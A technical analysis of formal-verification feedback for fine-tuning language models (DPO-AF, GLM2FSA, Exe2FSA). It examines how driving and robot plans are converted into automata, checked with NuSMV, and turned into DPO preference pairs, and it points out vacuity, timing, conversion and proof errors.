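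If the researchers used the printed version, fine-tuning would have taught the model to drive through clear stop signs. Their procedure keeps only programs that satisfy every rule and trains the model to imitate them, so a program that stops at a clear sign would never enter the training data. Yang and colleagues report that fine-tuning brings the probability of compliant programs to nearly 100%, but they use the same formula to select the training data and to grade the fine-tuned model, so this figure wouldn't reveal the mistake.

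A wrong formula produces the same wrong result every time. Human raters also make mistakes, but theirs vary from one answer to the next, and someone who sees a robot drive through a stop sign may object.

Comparing one rule book with another can reveal this kind of error. DPO-AF's rule 4 requires a car at a stop sign to stop eventually. If the sign stays in view and no traffic ever comes, no controller can satisfy both rule 4 and the robot formula as printed.

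The robot rules also fail the test with trivial controllers. All seven rules only forbid actions, so a program that does nothing satisfies them all.

### Vacuity and coverage

A formula of the form □(condition → requirement) passes vacuously if the condition never occurs. The standard check in the model-checking literature is to test whether □¬condition also holds. If it does, the rule has not tested the controller. More generally, a formula passes vacuously if some part of it could be replaced with any formula without making the whole fail.

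The fine-tuned left-turn controller reportedly satisfies all 15 rules in the three-state model of a light with a turn arrow. That model contains no stop sign, no car from the left or right, no ordinary green light, and no pedestrian on the right or in front, so no controller can break rules 4, 5, 9, 10, 11, 13, 14 or 15. Rule 6 can't fail either, because the paper's NuSMV code limits the controller's action to the four values the rule lists. Every controller therefore satisfies at least these nine rules, and one that turned left at every moment would satisfy 11 of the 15.

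Some vacuous passes don't affect how DPO-AF ranks answers. For example, any answer passes a rule about stop signs at a junction without one, so when DPO-AF compares two answers in the same model, both get the same credit and their ranking doesn't change. But these passes inflate the percentage of rules satisfied. Passing "all 15 rules" could mean passing only six that the answer could have failed.

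A vacuity check examines one rule at a time, so it can't detect missing rules. Coverage checks look for them by changing the system slightly and running the verification again. If every rule still passes, no rule constrains the behaviour that changed. For example, if a controller stops for a pedestrian during a left turn on a green arrow and the user changes that "stop" to "turn left", none of the forbidden-action rules fails. This shows that the rules for left turns have a gap. The check only works if the environment model contains the situation, but the three-state model has no state with both a pedestrian and a green arrow.

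### A procedure for testing a rule book

Most of the problems above are cheap to find before training starts. Someone writing rules for DPO-AF or a similar method could proceed as follows:

1. Score trivial controllers, including one that never moves, one that never stops and one that alternates. If any of them comes close to the scores of real answers, the rules need work.
2. Look for implied rules. In the conservative environment, with the car free to take any action at any moment, the model checker can test whether "rule 9 → rule 11" holds on every run. If it does, rule 11 adds nothing except weight. The checker can also test whether any run satisfies all the rules together.
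3. Run a vacuity check on every pass and a coverage check on the set as a whole.
4. Pair each prohibition with a progress rule for the task. For a right turn, rule 5 could go with □◇(¬car from left ∧ ¬pedestrian at right) → ◇ turn right, which requires the car to turn eventually if gaps keep appearing. The parked car and the alternating car both fail this rule.
5. Rank the rules by importance.

Rulebooks for self-driving cars rank rules by priority. Breaking any number of less important rules is better than breaking a more important one. Avoiding pedestrians might come first, followed by avoiding other cars, obeying lights and signs, and making progress. Li and colleagues mention that their own system could use a simple version of this by checking the most important rules first.

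Priorities would stop DPO-AF from preferring the answer that hits a pedestrian. They would also favor the parked car, which breaks only progress rules and so would beat every answer that breaks a safety rule. This preference is sensible for a car on the road, but a language model trained on it could learn to answer every question with "stop". A designer could avoid this by discarding answers that fail the task's progress rule before ranking the rest.

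## Turning the language model's answer into an automaton

DPO-AF converts an answer in three stages: rewording, parsing and building the automaton. If there is a mistake at any stage, the model checker checks a controller that differs from the answer.

### From the answer to parsed steps

The first prompt is "Steps for" followed by the task, and the language model completes it with a numbered list. In the original GLM2FSA, Yang and colleagues also bias the language model towards the keywords that the later stages recognise. They can ask for substeps of any step, and each substep becomes a state of its own. In a plan for finding a dentist, for example, they expanded only the step about researching clinics, and within it only the substep about checking the insurer's list.

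For DPO-AF, Yang and colleagues added a second prompt, in which they list the propositions and actions and ask the same model to rephrase its steps using those terms. For example, "Start moving forward" becomes "execute the action go straight".

The parser, built on the language-processing library spaCy, labels each word's part of speech and joins each verb to its noun to form a verb phrase, such as "cross road". It reduces words to their base form so that a change of tense or number doesn't create a new symbol. This can remove an important distinction. For example, "cars are passing" and "cars have passed" both become "car pass", although a pedestrian should wait in the first case and can cross in the second. The parser treats a verb phrase as an action unless a keyword marks it as a condition, and it translates "and", "or" and "not" into logical symbols.

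### The transition rules

GLM2FSA creates one state for each step and starts in the first step's state. After the last step it adds an absorbing state, where the controller stays forever and outputs ε. The keywords in a step determine the transitions out of its state. In the table, qᵢ is the state for the current step, and each pair gives a condition and an output.

| Kind of step | Parsed phrase | Transitions from qᵢ |
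|---|---|---|
| Default | dial number | (true, dial number) to the next state |
| Jump | proceed [1] | (true, ε) to the state for step 1 |
| If | if no car, cross | (no car, cross) to the next state; (car, ε) back to qᵢ |
| If/else | if no car, cross; if car, stay | (no car, cross) to one state; (car, stay) to another |
| Wait | wait car pass, cross | (car pass, cross) to the next state; (¬car pass, ε) back to qᵢ |
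| Until | stay until car pass | (¬car pass, stay) back to qᵢ; (car pass, ε) to the next state |

The "if" rule makes the controller wait until the condition holds. In ordinary instructions, "if" often means to skip the step when the condition is false. Someone who reads "if the door is locked, unlock it" and finds the door open will walk through, but a GLM2FSA controller would wait until the door was locked.

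This affects the fine-tuned model's left turn. Its second step is to stop if the arrow is not green, and its third is to turn left if the arrow is green. Under the "if" rule, a car that arrives on a green arrow waits at the second step until the arrow goes out, then waits at the third step for the next green. The if/else rule would give the intended behaviour, but GLM2FSA handles each step separately and these conditions are in different steps. The NuSMV code printed for this controller does treat them as an if/else, so it doesn't follow the rules above. If the arrow keeps changing, checking the 15 traffic rules would not reveal the delay, because the rules about moving set no deadline.

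### The two right-turn automata

For "turn right at the traffic light", the model gave five steps before fine-tuning. The table follows them through the conversion.

| Step | First answer, shortened | Reworded and parsed | Transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Watch for the light | observe traffic light | q₀ to q₁: (true, observe traffic light) |
| 2 | On green, move forward | if green traffic light, go straight | q₁ to q₂: (green, go straight); q₁ to q₁: (¬green, ε) |
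| 3 | Look left for traffic | observe car from left | q₂ to q₃: (true, observe car from left) |
| 4 | If there is none, check for pedestrians on the right | if no car from left, check pedestrian at right | q₃ to q₄: (¬car from left, check pedestrian at right); q₃ to q₃: (car from left, ε) |
| 5 | If it is safe, turn right | if no pedestrian at right, turn right | q₄ to q₅: (¬pedestrian at right, turn right); q₄ to q₄: (pedestrian at right, ε) |
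| End | | | q₅ to q₅: (true, ε) |

The last row follows from GLM2FSA's rule for the absorbing state. The published drawing doesn't label this loop.

In q₄, the decision to turn depends only on the pedestrian, so the controller can turn in front of a car from the left and break rule 5. The first answer made the turn conditional on safety, and most drivers would not call it safe to turn in front of a car. But the rewording narrowed "safe" to "no pedestrian at right". If it had produced "no car from left and no pedestrian at right", the last transition would have satisfied rule 5 in every environment. The fault that Yang and colleagues use to show the value of formal verification may therefore have come from the rewording rather than the original fifth step.

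Yang and colleagues acknowledge that rewording can introduce violations, and one of their aims in fine-tuning is to reduce these mistakes. This is reasonable, but it makes the score harder to interpret. An answer can rank higher because it describes better driving or because its wording is easier to convert, and the number of satisfied rules doesn't show which.

After fine-tuning, the model gave three steps: observe the light, check for a car on the left and a pedestrian on the right, and turn if neither is there.

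| Step | Transitions |
|---|---|
| 1 | q₀ to q₁: (true, observe traffic light) |
| 2 | q₁ to q₂: (true, check car from left and pedestrian at right) |
| 3 | q₂ to q₃: (¬car from left ∧ ¬pedestrian at right, turn right); q₂ to q₂: (car from left ∨ pedestrian at right, ε) |
| End | q₃ to q₃: (true, ε) |

This controller checks for both dangers at the moment it turns, so it satisfies rules 5 and 9 in every environment. But the first step has no keyword, so its transition is unconditional, and no later condition mentions the light, so the controller turns on red whenever the way is clear. The 15 rules allow this because rule 11 only requires that no car is coming from the left. A human driver would probably take "observe the traffic light" to mean obeying it.

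### Pauses and timing

While the controller looks at the light or waits for a car to pass, it outputs "observe traffic light" or ε. Neither is one of the four driving actions, but rule 6 requires one of those at every moment. The score therefore depends on what the car is taken to be doing during these pauses. The table compares two interpretations for the three-step controller at an ordinary traffic light, assuming that the road eventually clears.

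| During a pause, the car … | Rules broken | Why |
|---|---|---|
| does none of the four actions | 1, 6, 8 | Rule 6 fails at the first moment, and the car never stops for a pedestrian or a light that isn't green |
| stops | 10 | After the turn the car stops forever, even when the light is green again |

Yang and colleagues report that this controller satisfies all 15 rules, so they presumably used some other convention. Counting every pause as a stop and sending the finished controller back to its first step would work, provided gaps in the traffic keep appearing. The NuSMV code is close to this because it outputs "stop" whenever the way is blocked and has no finished state.

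The code also delays the turn: in the automaton, the controller turns at the same moment it detects a clear road, but in the code it turns one moment later, when a car may be arriving, as with the left turn. The fine-tuned controller therefore fails both of the sample rules printed below it, which forbid turning right when there is a pedestrian on the right or a car from the left. The rules would need a "next" operator to match this timing, as in □(car from left → ○¬turn right), and the traffic would have to be predictable enough for a careful controller to satisfy them.

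The code for the controller from before fine-tuning matches its automaton less closely. It checks for cars from the right instead of the left, doesn't check for pedestrians, and doesn't keep track of earlier steps. It may correspond to a different answer from the language model.

### Synonyms and unfamiliar phrases

Before DPO-AF introduced the rewording prompt, GLM2FSA handled synonyms by asking the language model whether each pair of phrases has the same effect. If the answer is yes, GLM2FSA replaces one phrase with the other. In the modem example, this matched "disconnect the router's power source" in the plan with "turn off the router" in the environment model. Twenty phrases require 190 pairwise comparisons, so a fixed vocabulary is more practical for large tasks.

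Yang and colleagues warn that unmatched synonyms can cause unexpected failures. A controller that outputs "make a right turn" will never satisfy a rule that requires "turn right" to happen eventually. They can also cause unexpected passes, because the same controller can't break a rule that forbids "turn right". Unexpected passes are more dangerous because nobody has a reason to investigate them. Eight of the 15 traffic rules forbid driving actions, so a poorly reworded answer could gain points and rank above a correctly reworded one. A simple precaution is to reject any answer that contains an action outside the vocabulary.

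Some automata are strange because they accurately reproduce strange instructions in the text. When GPT-3 expanded "cross the road" into substeps, the substeps included looking both ways again after reaching the other side and returning to the first step if cars were coming. The resulting controller may cross the road a second time. The model checker can find this kind of fault because the conversion preserves it in the automaton.

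Verification can't detect a difference between the text and the automaton because it examines only the automaton. If the conversion is unfaithful, a proof about the automaton doesn't apply to the answer. A car that runs the automaton still has a verified controller, but a person who follows the written steps has no such guarantee. Fine-tuning also makes the model more likely to produce those written steps, so conversion errors affect training even if no car ever uses the text.

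### Exe2FSA: starting from a program

The group's later work avoids English altogether. GPT-4o-mini receives a list of functions that a robot offers and writes a program that calls them. Some functions report what the robot perceives. For example, pedestrian_observed() returns true or false. Others, such as velocity_publisher() and stop(), make the robot act. Yang and colleagues assign a proposition to each function, so a call to velocity_publisher() becomes "publish velocity". Exe2FSA then builds the automaton as follows:

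1. A standard parser converts the program into an abstract syntax tree, which shows how its statements are nested.
2. Exe2FSA goes through the branches in order. When it reaches a keyword with nothing further nested inside it, a component called the keyword processor looks up the matching rule and returns a small automaton.
3. If a branch contains further nesting, Exe2FSA applies the same procedure to the inner statements first.
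4. It links the small automata with unconditional transitions to form one large automaton.

The last step of the printed pseudocode links each new piece to the start of the previous piece instead of its end, which appears to be a mistake. If a program waits while a pedestrian is present and then drives, the resulting automaton could skip the wait and drive immediately. The software itself is probably correct, since one of the two outdoor programs passed the check and such a shortcut would probably have made it fail.

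Exe2FSA also differs from GLM2FSA in attaching actions to states instead of transitions, so an action comes one moment after the observation that led to it. The outdoor robot's pedestrian rule accounts for this delay with a "next" operator, but the indoor robot's rule, □(¬(person ∧ backpack) → ¬ask), does not. In the conservative environment model, the backpack can always disappear between the observation and the question, so under the printed definitions every program that asks for help breaks the indoor rule. Yang and colleagues nevertheless report that one such program passed, which suggests that they used different timing for this check.

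Code has two advantages over prose. Its grammar defines what "if" does when the condition is false, so the parser doesn't have to guess. The robot also runs the program itself, so no separate rewording is needed. However, the keyword processor can't convert a construct unless it has a built-in rule for it, whereas GLM2FSA accepts almost any numbered sentence but may misinterpret it. A failed conversion is less useful than a misinterpreted sentence but also less dangerous, because the failure is easy to notice.

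The automaton still leaves out parts of the program. Yang and colleagues omit variable assignments from the automata they show because the rules don't mention them. This omission is harmless only if no condition depends on those variables. The "publish velocity" proposition also doesn't record the speed or direction, so a left turn and a right turn look the same in the automaton.

### Language models that write the machine directly

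A language model can also write the state machine itself, without GLM2FSA or Exe2FSA. *Structure- and Event-Driven Frameworks for State Machine Modeling with Large Language Models* (Abdulkarim, Boyd and colleagues, 2026) tested this on eight exercises from an undergraduate course, including a dishwasher and a chess clock. It compared the results with experts' solutions using the F1 score, which is 1 if the model finds every element and adds no wrong ones. With a single prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.90 for states but 0.75 for transitions. GPT-4o scored only 0.23 for guards (the conditions on transitions) and 0.00 for actions.

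Both models are from 2024, and the scoring was strict because it counted a guard or action as wrong if its transition was wrong. Still, the weak point is the same as in the right-turn example, where the rewording kept the step but lost part of its condition.

The DPO-AF paper gives no error rate for GLM2FSA's conversion. *Designing FSMs Specifications from Requirements with GPT 4.0* (Nguena Timo, Rodriguez and Avellaneda, 2026) compares a generated machine with a correct reference machine and sorts the differences into four types: an extra transition, a missing transition, a wrong output and a wrong next state. It also runs the two machines in parallel to search for an input sequence that produces different outputs. If there is none, the machines behave identically even if their diagrams look different. Researchers could measure GLM2FSA's errors by writing reference automata for a sample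 of driving answers and applying the same test, though it would need adapting because GLM2FSA allows several transitions under the same input.

Robot developers often use behaviour trees, which arrange small actions and checks in a hierarchy and specify what to do when one fails. According to *ORDER* (2026), most systems that generate these trees treat them as free text, and small models then produce trees with invalid syntax. *BTGenBot-2* (2026) restricts the output to the required file format and a closed list of nodes and actions, and generates a new tree if the output is malformed. This prevents unfamiliar actions from reaching the robot, but the tree can still put permitted actions in the wrong order.

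*BehaVerify* (Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) reduces the gap between the controller that is checked and the one that runs. The tool takes a behaviour tree written in a language with precise semantics, translates it for the model checker nuXmv, and can generate Python or Haskell code from the same tree. A language model's tree would have to be in that language, but no further interpretation of English would be needed.

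The most detailed error rates come from industrial control. Programmable logic controllers run factory machinery in repeated scans, each of which reads the inputs, runs the program and updates the outputs. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, asked eight language models to write such programs for 301 tasks and compared the outputs with those of a reference program after every scan. GPT-5.5 did best when writing programs directly. Of its programs, 96.68% compiled but only 84.39% matched the reference after every scan. The gap between the two rates averaged 11.92 percentage points across the eight models and four generation methods.

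Longer programs were much harder to generate correctly. When the reference program had at most 20 lines, 87.17% of directly generated programs passed, but only 48.61% passed when it had more than 80. The five- and three-step driving controllers are closer in length to the short programs, although the additional translation from prose could introduce errors in their conditions.

Chen and colleagues examined 157 directly generated programs that ran but gave wrong outputs. The most common errors were in how the program updated its outputs (27.4%), arithmetic and boundary conditions (22.3%), and timing or the order of calls (15.9%). In one program, GPT-4o had to move four bits one place along, but it overwrote the first bit before copying its old value, so the new value spread to all four places in a single scan. A later reset hid the mistake, and the final outputs were correct.

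Checking only the final scan would have missed 98 of the 157 faulty programs, and checking every fifth scan would have missed 34. A model checker examines every moment, but it would have caught the faulty bits only if someone had written a rule about how they should move. Comparing with a reference program needs no such rule but covers only the input sequences the researchers chose.

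## Checking the controller against the specifications

A controller acts only when it receives inputs, so Yang and colleagues combine it with the environment model to form a product automaton. They then use NuSMV to check the product against one specification at a time.

### The product automaton

Each state of the product is a pair (p, q), where p is a state of the environment and q is a state of the controller. The product can move from (p, q) to (p′, q′) if:

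- the controller has a transition from q to q′ whose condition holds in p, and
- the environment can go from p to p′.

The label of the move consists of the propositions true in p and the actions the controller outputs, so an observation and the controller's response to it occur in the same time step. A run can start in any environment state, with the controller in q₀.

The product of a working traffic light and the two-state controller for driving straight across has only six pairs:

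| Pair | Controller's output | Next pair |
|---|---|---|
| (red, q₀) | stop | (green, q₀) |
| (green, q₀) | go straight | (yellow, q₁) |
| (yellow, q₀) | stop | (red, q₀) |
| (yellow, q₁) | ε | (red, q₁) |
| (red, q₁) | ε | (green, q₁) |
| (green, q₁) | ε | (yellow, q₁) |

Rule 3 forbids going straight unless the light is green. A program can check this by starting from the first three pairs, following every move, and examining each label until it finds no new pairs. Only one move includes "go straight", and the light is green then, so the rule holds.

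No single move can break a liveness rule, so the checker looks for a loop that does. Rule 8 requires the car to stop eventually whenever the light is not green. The last three pairs form a loop that includes red and yellow lights but no stop. The controller enters this loop after driving across, so it breaks the rule. The *NuSMV 2.7 Tutorial* (Cavada, Cimatti and colleagues) describes the same two kinds of counterexample: a finite sequence for a safety property, and a finite beginning followed by a loop for a liveness property.

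The product can have deadlocks even if the environment model has none, since the controller may lack a transition for some input. Cavada and colleagues warn that deadlocks can make specifications vacuously true. For example, if GLM2FSA left out the loop on the controller's final state, the checker would ignore every run with a right turn, because each would end just after the turn.

### The right-turn counterexample

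For the five-step right turn, Yang and colleagues print NuSMV's counterexample as (p₀, q₃), (p₄, q₄), (p₁, q₅), which are the last three pairs of the run.

| Pair | Situation | What the controller does |
|---|---|---|
| (p₀, q₃) | No car from the left | Checks for a pedestrian on the right and moves to q₄ |
| (p₄, q₄) | Light not green, car from the left, no pedestrian on the right | Turns right and moves to q₅ |
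| (p₁, q₅) | Makes no difference | Has finished |

The violation happens in the second row, one moment after the controller checked for cars. Yang and colleagues say the turn breaks rule 5, but it also breaks rules 9 and 11, so the answer loses at least three points for this one fault.

### Acting on an outdated check

The controller acts on information that was correct when it checked but is now out of date. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error, and it appears in five of the group's published examples.

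| Controller | What it checks | What it does next | What has changed when it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right turn, before fine-tuning | No car from the left | Checks for pedestrians, then turns | A car has arrived |
| Left turn, before fine-tuning | The arrow is green | Waits for a gap, then turns | The arrow has gone out |
| Crossing the road | The pedestrian light is green | Waits for cars to pass, then crosses | The light has turned red |
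| Outdoor robot | A pedestrian is ahead | Stops, then drives on | A second pedestrian has arrived |
| Backpack task | The backpack is in the room | Asks one person, who says no, then asks another | The first person has taken the backpack |

In the GLM2FSA experiments, the road-crossing plan passed verification on the third attempt. Yang and colleagues required the controller to reach the goal eventually, provided that moments with a green light and no cars kept recurring. GPT-3's first plan failed because it never approached the crossing, so the environment stayed in its initial state forever. GPT-3 added that step at the user's request. The second plan failed because the checker found a run in which the light turns red while the pedestrian is waiting for cars to pass. The user then asked GPT-3 to make crossing conditional on both a green light and no cars, and the third plan passed.

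Testing every condition in the step that acts on it fixes all five cases. The fine-tuned right-turn controller already does this.

The automaton treats a turn as a single moment, but a real turn takes several seconds. If a pedestrian steps out halfway through, the controller has already reached its final state and no longer reacts. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure assumes every action succeeds. Modelling the turn as several steps, with a check in each, would expose this problem.

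### Timing in the published NuSMV code

The supplement to the DPO-AF paper contains NuSMV code for four controllers: the left and right turns, each before and after fine-tuning. The following analysis applies the rules of the NuSMV language to the code as printed and is not from the paper.

In the module for the fine-tuned right turn, the action starts as "stop" and lags one time step behind the observations, because the module sets the "next" action from what is true now. FBK's *nuXmv 2.0.0 User Manual* (2019), which documents NuSMV's successor, defines "next" as a variable's value at the following time step.

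Nothing in the module constrains the road, so the controller can break its own pedestrian rule, □(pedestrian at right → ¬turn right), in two steps:

| Moment | Car from left | Pedestrian at right | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | No | stop |
| 1 | No | Yes | turn right |

The controller chooses its action at moment 1 based on the clear road at moment 0, although a pedestrian has since arrived. This is another outdated check, but it comes from the code, not the fine-tuned answer.

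The fine-tuned left-turn module has the same delay. Its first sample rule allows a turn only on a green or flashing arrow, but uses an undeclared variable for the green arrow. Once the declared variable replaces it, the rule fails because the arrow can go out just before the car turns. The second rule requires the car to turn left again and again, and fails if the arrow never turns green.

The code also has no variable for the controller's state. Each module chooses the next action from what is true now, so it can't represent a controller that has finished checking for cars and moved on to pedestrians. The published right-turn counterexample refers to states q₃, q₄ and q₅, so it can't have come from this code.

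The calculation scores the four modules against the 15 traffic rules. It leaves the road unconstrained, as in the printed code, and treats "pedestrian in front", which the code doesn't declare, as another free variable.

| Module | Rules satisfied | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Left turn, before fine-tuning | 1, 3, 5, 6, 11, 14, 15 | 7 |
| Left turn, after fine-tuning | 3, 5, 6, 11, 14, 15 | 6 |
| Right turn, before fine-tuning | 2, 6, 8, 10, 12 | 5 |
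| Right turn, after fine-tuning | 2, 3, 6, 12, 14 | 5 |

Fine-tuning leaves the right-turn score unchanged and lowers the left-turn score by one, because the original left-turn module stops whenever there is a pedestrian on either side, while the fine-tuned one keeps turning as long as the arrow is green. (If "pedestrian" in rule 1 also includes someone in front, the two left-turn modules tie.) If DPO-AF had ranked the answers with this code, it would have tied the two right turns and placed the original left turn above the fine-tuned one, which the paper describes as better.

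The earlier left-turn module also contains an instruction that never runs. It is supposed to make the car go straight after turning left, but it comes fourth in a list of cases. NuSMV uses the first case whose condition holds, and the first three cover every possible situation.

A reader can't reproduce the published results from the printed listing. It has no main module to connect the controllers to an environment, and its script runs NuSMV on rules called "phi_1" and "phi_2", although the code names them "sample_phi_1" and "sample_phi_2". In a University of Edinburgh handout, the same command uses the rule's exact name from the handout's code. These problems don't prove that the published results are wrong, since the researchers presumably ran different code and printed a simplified version.

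The code for the earlier GLM2FSA work is closer to the definitions. It has a variable for the controller's state, and it reads the condition and chooses the action for the same moment. But a pedestrian who finds the light red moves to state 12, which belongs to the plan for roads without a light, instead of staying in state 22. From there the pedestrian crosses as soon as no car is coming, even on red. This is probably a typo. The check wouldn't reveal it, because the environment model treats any crossing without a car as a success.

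### Checking recorded runs

When nobody can supply an environment model, Yang and colleagues run the controller in the system itself or in a simulator such as CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. At each time step, the simulator provides the propositions and the controller provides the action. The result is a recording of at most N steps, which a program can test against each rule. After several runs, the score for a rule φ is

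P_φ = number of recordings that satisfy φ / total number of recordings.

An answer's score on each rule is the percentage of recordings that satisfy that rule. If 47 of 50 recordings satisfy rule 5, for example, the answer scores 94% on rule 5. An answer with higher scores ranks above one with lower scores, but Yang and colleagues don't specify how to rank two answers when each does better on a different rule.

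A model checker fails a controller for a single bad run, however unlikely. The recordings distinguish a controller that breaks a rule once in a thousand drives from one that breaks it every time, which could make them more useful for ranking. But they can miss rare violations. If a controller breaks a rule in 1% of drives, there is a 37% chance that 100 independent recordings will show no violation (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). The score also depends on how often the simulator creates the dangerous situation. If the simulator rarely sends a car from the left just after a controller has looked, both right-turn controllers will score well.

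### From the model to the real system

Yang and colleagues connect the two kinds of check with a theorem. M is the environment model, C the controller, S the real system, and G(C, S) a recording of the controller running in that system. If M captures complete information from S, then

M ⊗ C ⊨ φ ⟹ G(C, S) ⊨ φ.

If the product of the model and controller satisfies a rule, every recording of the controller in operation satisfies it. The proof is by contradiction. A recording that broke the rule would be a counterexample, and the checker would have found it because the model contains everything the system can do.

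"Complete information" means that the model includes every transition the system allows. The printed definition describes these transitions as pairs (σ, ¬σ), which literally covers only changes in which every proposition and action flips. It is presumably meant to cover any pair of labels that can follow each other. The three-state left-turn model, which has no traffic on a green arrow, fails this condition.

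The recording must also pair observations with actions as the product automaton does. If the simulator reports the state of the road at one moment and the car responds at the next, a controller that is safe in the automaton can break a rule in the recording, as in the NuSMV code.

Even with a complete model and matching timing, the theorem fails for rules with "eventually". Suppose that a controller always stops two moments after a pedestrian appears. It satisfies rule 1, □(pedestrian → ◇ stop), on every infinite run. Now suppose that the simulator records only three moments:

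| Moment | Situation | Action | Recorded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Road clear | go straight | Yes |
| 1 | Pedestrian | go straight | Yes |
| 2 | Pedestrian | go straight | Yes |
| 3 | Pedestrian | stop | No |

If a program treats the recording as the whole run, the rule fails because the recording shows no stop after the pedestrian appears. The car stops one moment after the recording ends, so the recording is not a counterexample to the formal result. However, the proof does not account for recordings that end before the car stops.

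The proof works for safety rules because once a recording contains a violation, no later event can undo it. Therefore, if a verified controller breaks a safety rule in operation, either the model is missing a transition or the two checks use different timing.

The published simulator results cover the first five rules, and two of these, rules 1 and 4, require the car to stop eventually. A controller that stops late could score lower in these results just because the recording ended before the car stopped. Counting every unfinished case as a pass would be no better, because no recording could then fail these rules. Another option is to mark unfinished cases as undecided and leave them out of the percentage, but adding a deadline to the rule is simpler.

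### Joining safe plans

The later work on robot programs includes a theorem about longer tasks. An outdoor robot might go straight, turn left and go straight again, with a separate program for each part. Yang and colleagues argue that if every program satisfies the safety rules, the whole route does too, so nobody needs to verify it separately.

To represent the route, they add transitions from states of the first product automaton to initial states of the second. The theorem has two conditions:

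1. Both automata satisfy the safety property.
2. If a stretch of behaviour hasn't broken the rule, adding the labels on the two sides of the join doesn't break it either.

The paper's abstract mentions only the first.

The theorem's conclusion holds for rules that compare each moment with the one before it, such as □(pedestrian → ○¬publish velocity). Any two consecutive moments fall within the first plan, across the join or within the second plan, and the two conditions cover all three cases. All seven of the paper's robot rules concern a single moment or two consecutive ones. Exe2FSA also starts every program in a state with no action, so the first moment of a new plan can't break the robot rules, which only forbid actions.

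But the theorem covers all safety properties, and for some of them it is false. Take the rule "sound the horn at most once", or □(horn → ○□¬horn). Suppose that two plans both consist of this sequence:

drive, sound the horn, drive.

Each plan satisfies the rule. The join adds two moments of driving without the horn, which can't break a rule that still holds, so the second condition is also satisfied. But the combined plan sounds the horn twice.

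The mistake is in the last part of the proof. Yang and colleagues divide a run into the part before the join, the join, and the part after it, and conclude that the part after the join can't cause a violation because the second plan is safe. But the second plan passed its check on the assumption that nobody had sounded the horn yet. Any rule that depends on more distant history has the same problem, such as "once a pedestrian has appeared, never turn right again".

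A model checker can handle such rules directly. The user connects the end of every plan to the start of every plan, including its own, and checks the resulting automaton once. This covers every possible order and would find the second horn. It also takes little computation, because joining plans in sequence adds their state counts instead of multiplying them. Ten plans with six controller states each have 60 states, whether the checker examines them separately or together. The joined automaton has extra transitions, but the theorem still saves much less computation than Yang and colleagues suggest.

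### The cost of checking

Extra propositions add much more checking work than longer answers do. Doubling the length of the six-state right-turn controller would only double its 6,144 pairs in the conservative model, but going from ten propositions to twenty would increase them to about 6.3 million.

The number of moves grows even faster. With ten propositions, each pair can lead to any of 1,024 environment states, so the 6,144 pairs have at least 6.29 million moves in total.

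By default, NuSMV represents whole sets of states and transitions as binary decision diagrams, which are compact graphs of logical formulas, so it doesn't have to list these moves one at a time. The size of a diagram depends more on how regular the set is than on how many members it has. An environment in which any state can follow any other is as regular as possible, because its transition formula is simply "true". The conservative model may therefore be much easier to check than its size suggests, which weakens Yang and colleagues' objection to it.

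The size of the search also depends on the formula. The standard method converts the negation of the rule into an automaton and searches the product of that automaton and the system. Most of the 15 driving rules need an automaton with only two states, which at most doubles the search. But in the worst case, the automaton grows exponentially with the length of the formula, which could be a problem for rules that include many assumptions about traffic, like those in the road-crossing code.

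NuSMV also offers bounded model checking, which searches for counterexamples of increasing length, from 0 up to a limit the user sets. This often finds short counterexamples quickly. The default limit of ten would be enough to find the right-turn fault, because the controller turns in its fifth step, but not a fault in the fifteenth step of a longer plan.

A rule may still be false if a bounded search reaches its limit without finding a counterexample. Cavada and colleagues give the example of a counter that runs from 0 to 7 and then restarts at 0. The claim that it reaches 2 only finitely many times is false, but the shortest counterexample is a full loop of eight steps, so a search with a limit of seven finds nothing. The script in the DPO-AF supplement uses the full check instead, which takes more computation on some systems but gives a definite answer whenever it finishes.

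## Turning verdicts into training data and fine-tuning

The model checker returns a yes or no for each rule, and these verdicts must be turned into a training signal before they can be used to fine-tune the language model. DPO-AF converts them into preferences between answers. Later projects use verdicts as rewards or to choose examples for the model to imitate, and some replace the yes or no with a graded score.

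### From verdicts to pairs

Yang and colleagues sample several answers to each driving task and compare them in pairs. N tasks with m answers each give at most N × m(m − 1)/2 pairs. Each training example consists of the prompt x, the preferred answer y_w and the rejected answer y_l.

Suppose that four answers to one task satisfy 15, 13, 13 and 9 of the 15 rules. They form six pairs:

| Pair | Scores | Preferred answer |
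|---|---|---|
| A and B | 15, 13 | A |
| A and C | 15, 13 | A |
| A and D | 15, 9 | A |
| B and C | 13, 13 | Tie |
| B and D | 13, 9 | B |
| C and D | 13, 9 | C |

Yang and colleagues give no rule for ties. The simplest solution is to drop them, because labelling a tie at random would push the model towards an arbitrary answer. But tied answers aren't necessarily equally good. On a road with traffic lights and pedestrians but no stop signs, a car that never moves breaks only rules 7 and 10, and a car that alternates between stopping and driving straight ahead breaks only rules 3 and 14. Both score 13, although the second car runs red lights and hits pedestrians.

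The pairs also don't record how much better one answer is than the other. A beats D by six rules and beats B by two, but each comparison counts as one preference. Ties become more common as the model improves. If later answers score 15, 15, 15 and 14, only three of the six pairs have a winner. A model that already does well on the rule book therefore produces fewer useful data points, although Yang and colleagues say that automated feedback can supply an unlimited number of data points.

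Sampling more answers per task reduces the number of answers that must be verified to get the same number of pairs. The driving experiment used about 3,000 pairs, which would take 500 tasks and 2,000 answers at four answers per task, or 67 tasks and 670 answers at ten. But each of the ten answers appears in nine pairs, so an error by GLM2FSA in converting one answer can spoil nine preferences.

The pairs contain the language model's original steps, not the reworded versions that GLM2FSA converts. Training on them can favour steps that are easy to reword, but it never directly corrects a bad rewording, such as changing "safe" to "no pedestrian at right".

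### The DPO objective

DPO compares the model in training with a reference model, usually a frozen copy from before training. For one pair, the loss is

L(θ) = −log σ(βΔ), where

Δ = [log π_θ(y_w | x) − log π_ref(y_w | x)] − [log π_θ(y_l | x) − log π_ref(y_l | x)].

- π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model, with its current weights θ, gives the answer y to the prompt x.
- π_ref(y | x) is the same probability for the reference model.
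- Δ is the margin, which Yang and colleagues call the marginal preference. It measures how much more training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer than that of the rejected one.
- σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- β is a positive constant. With a larger β, a smaller margin is enough to bring the loss down, so the model has less reason to move away from the reference.

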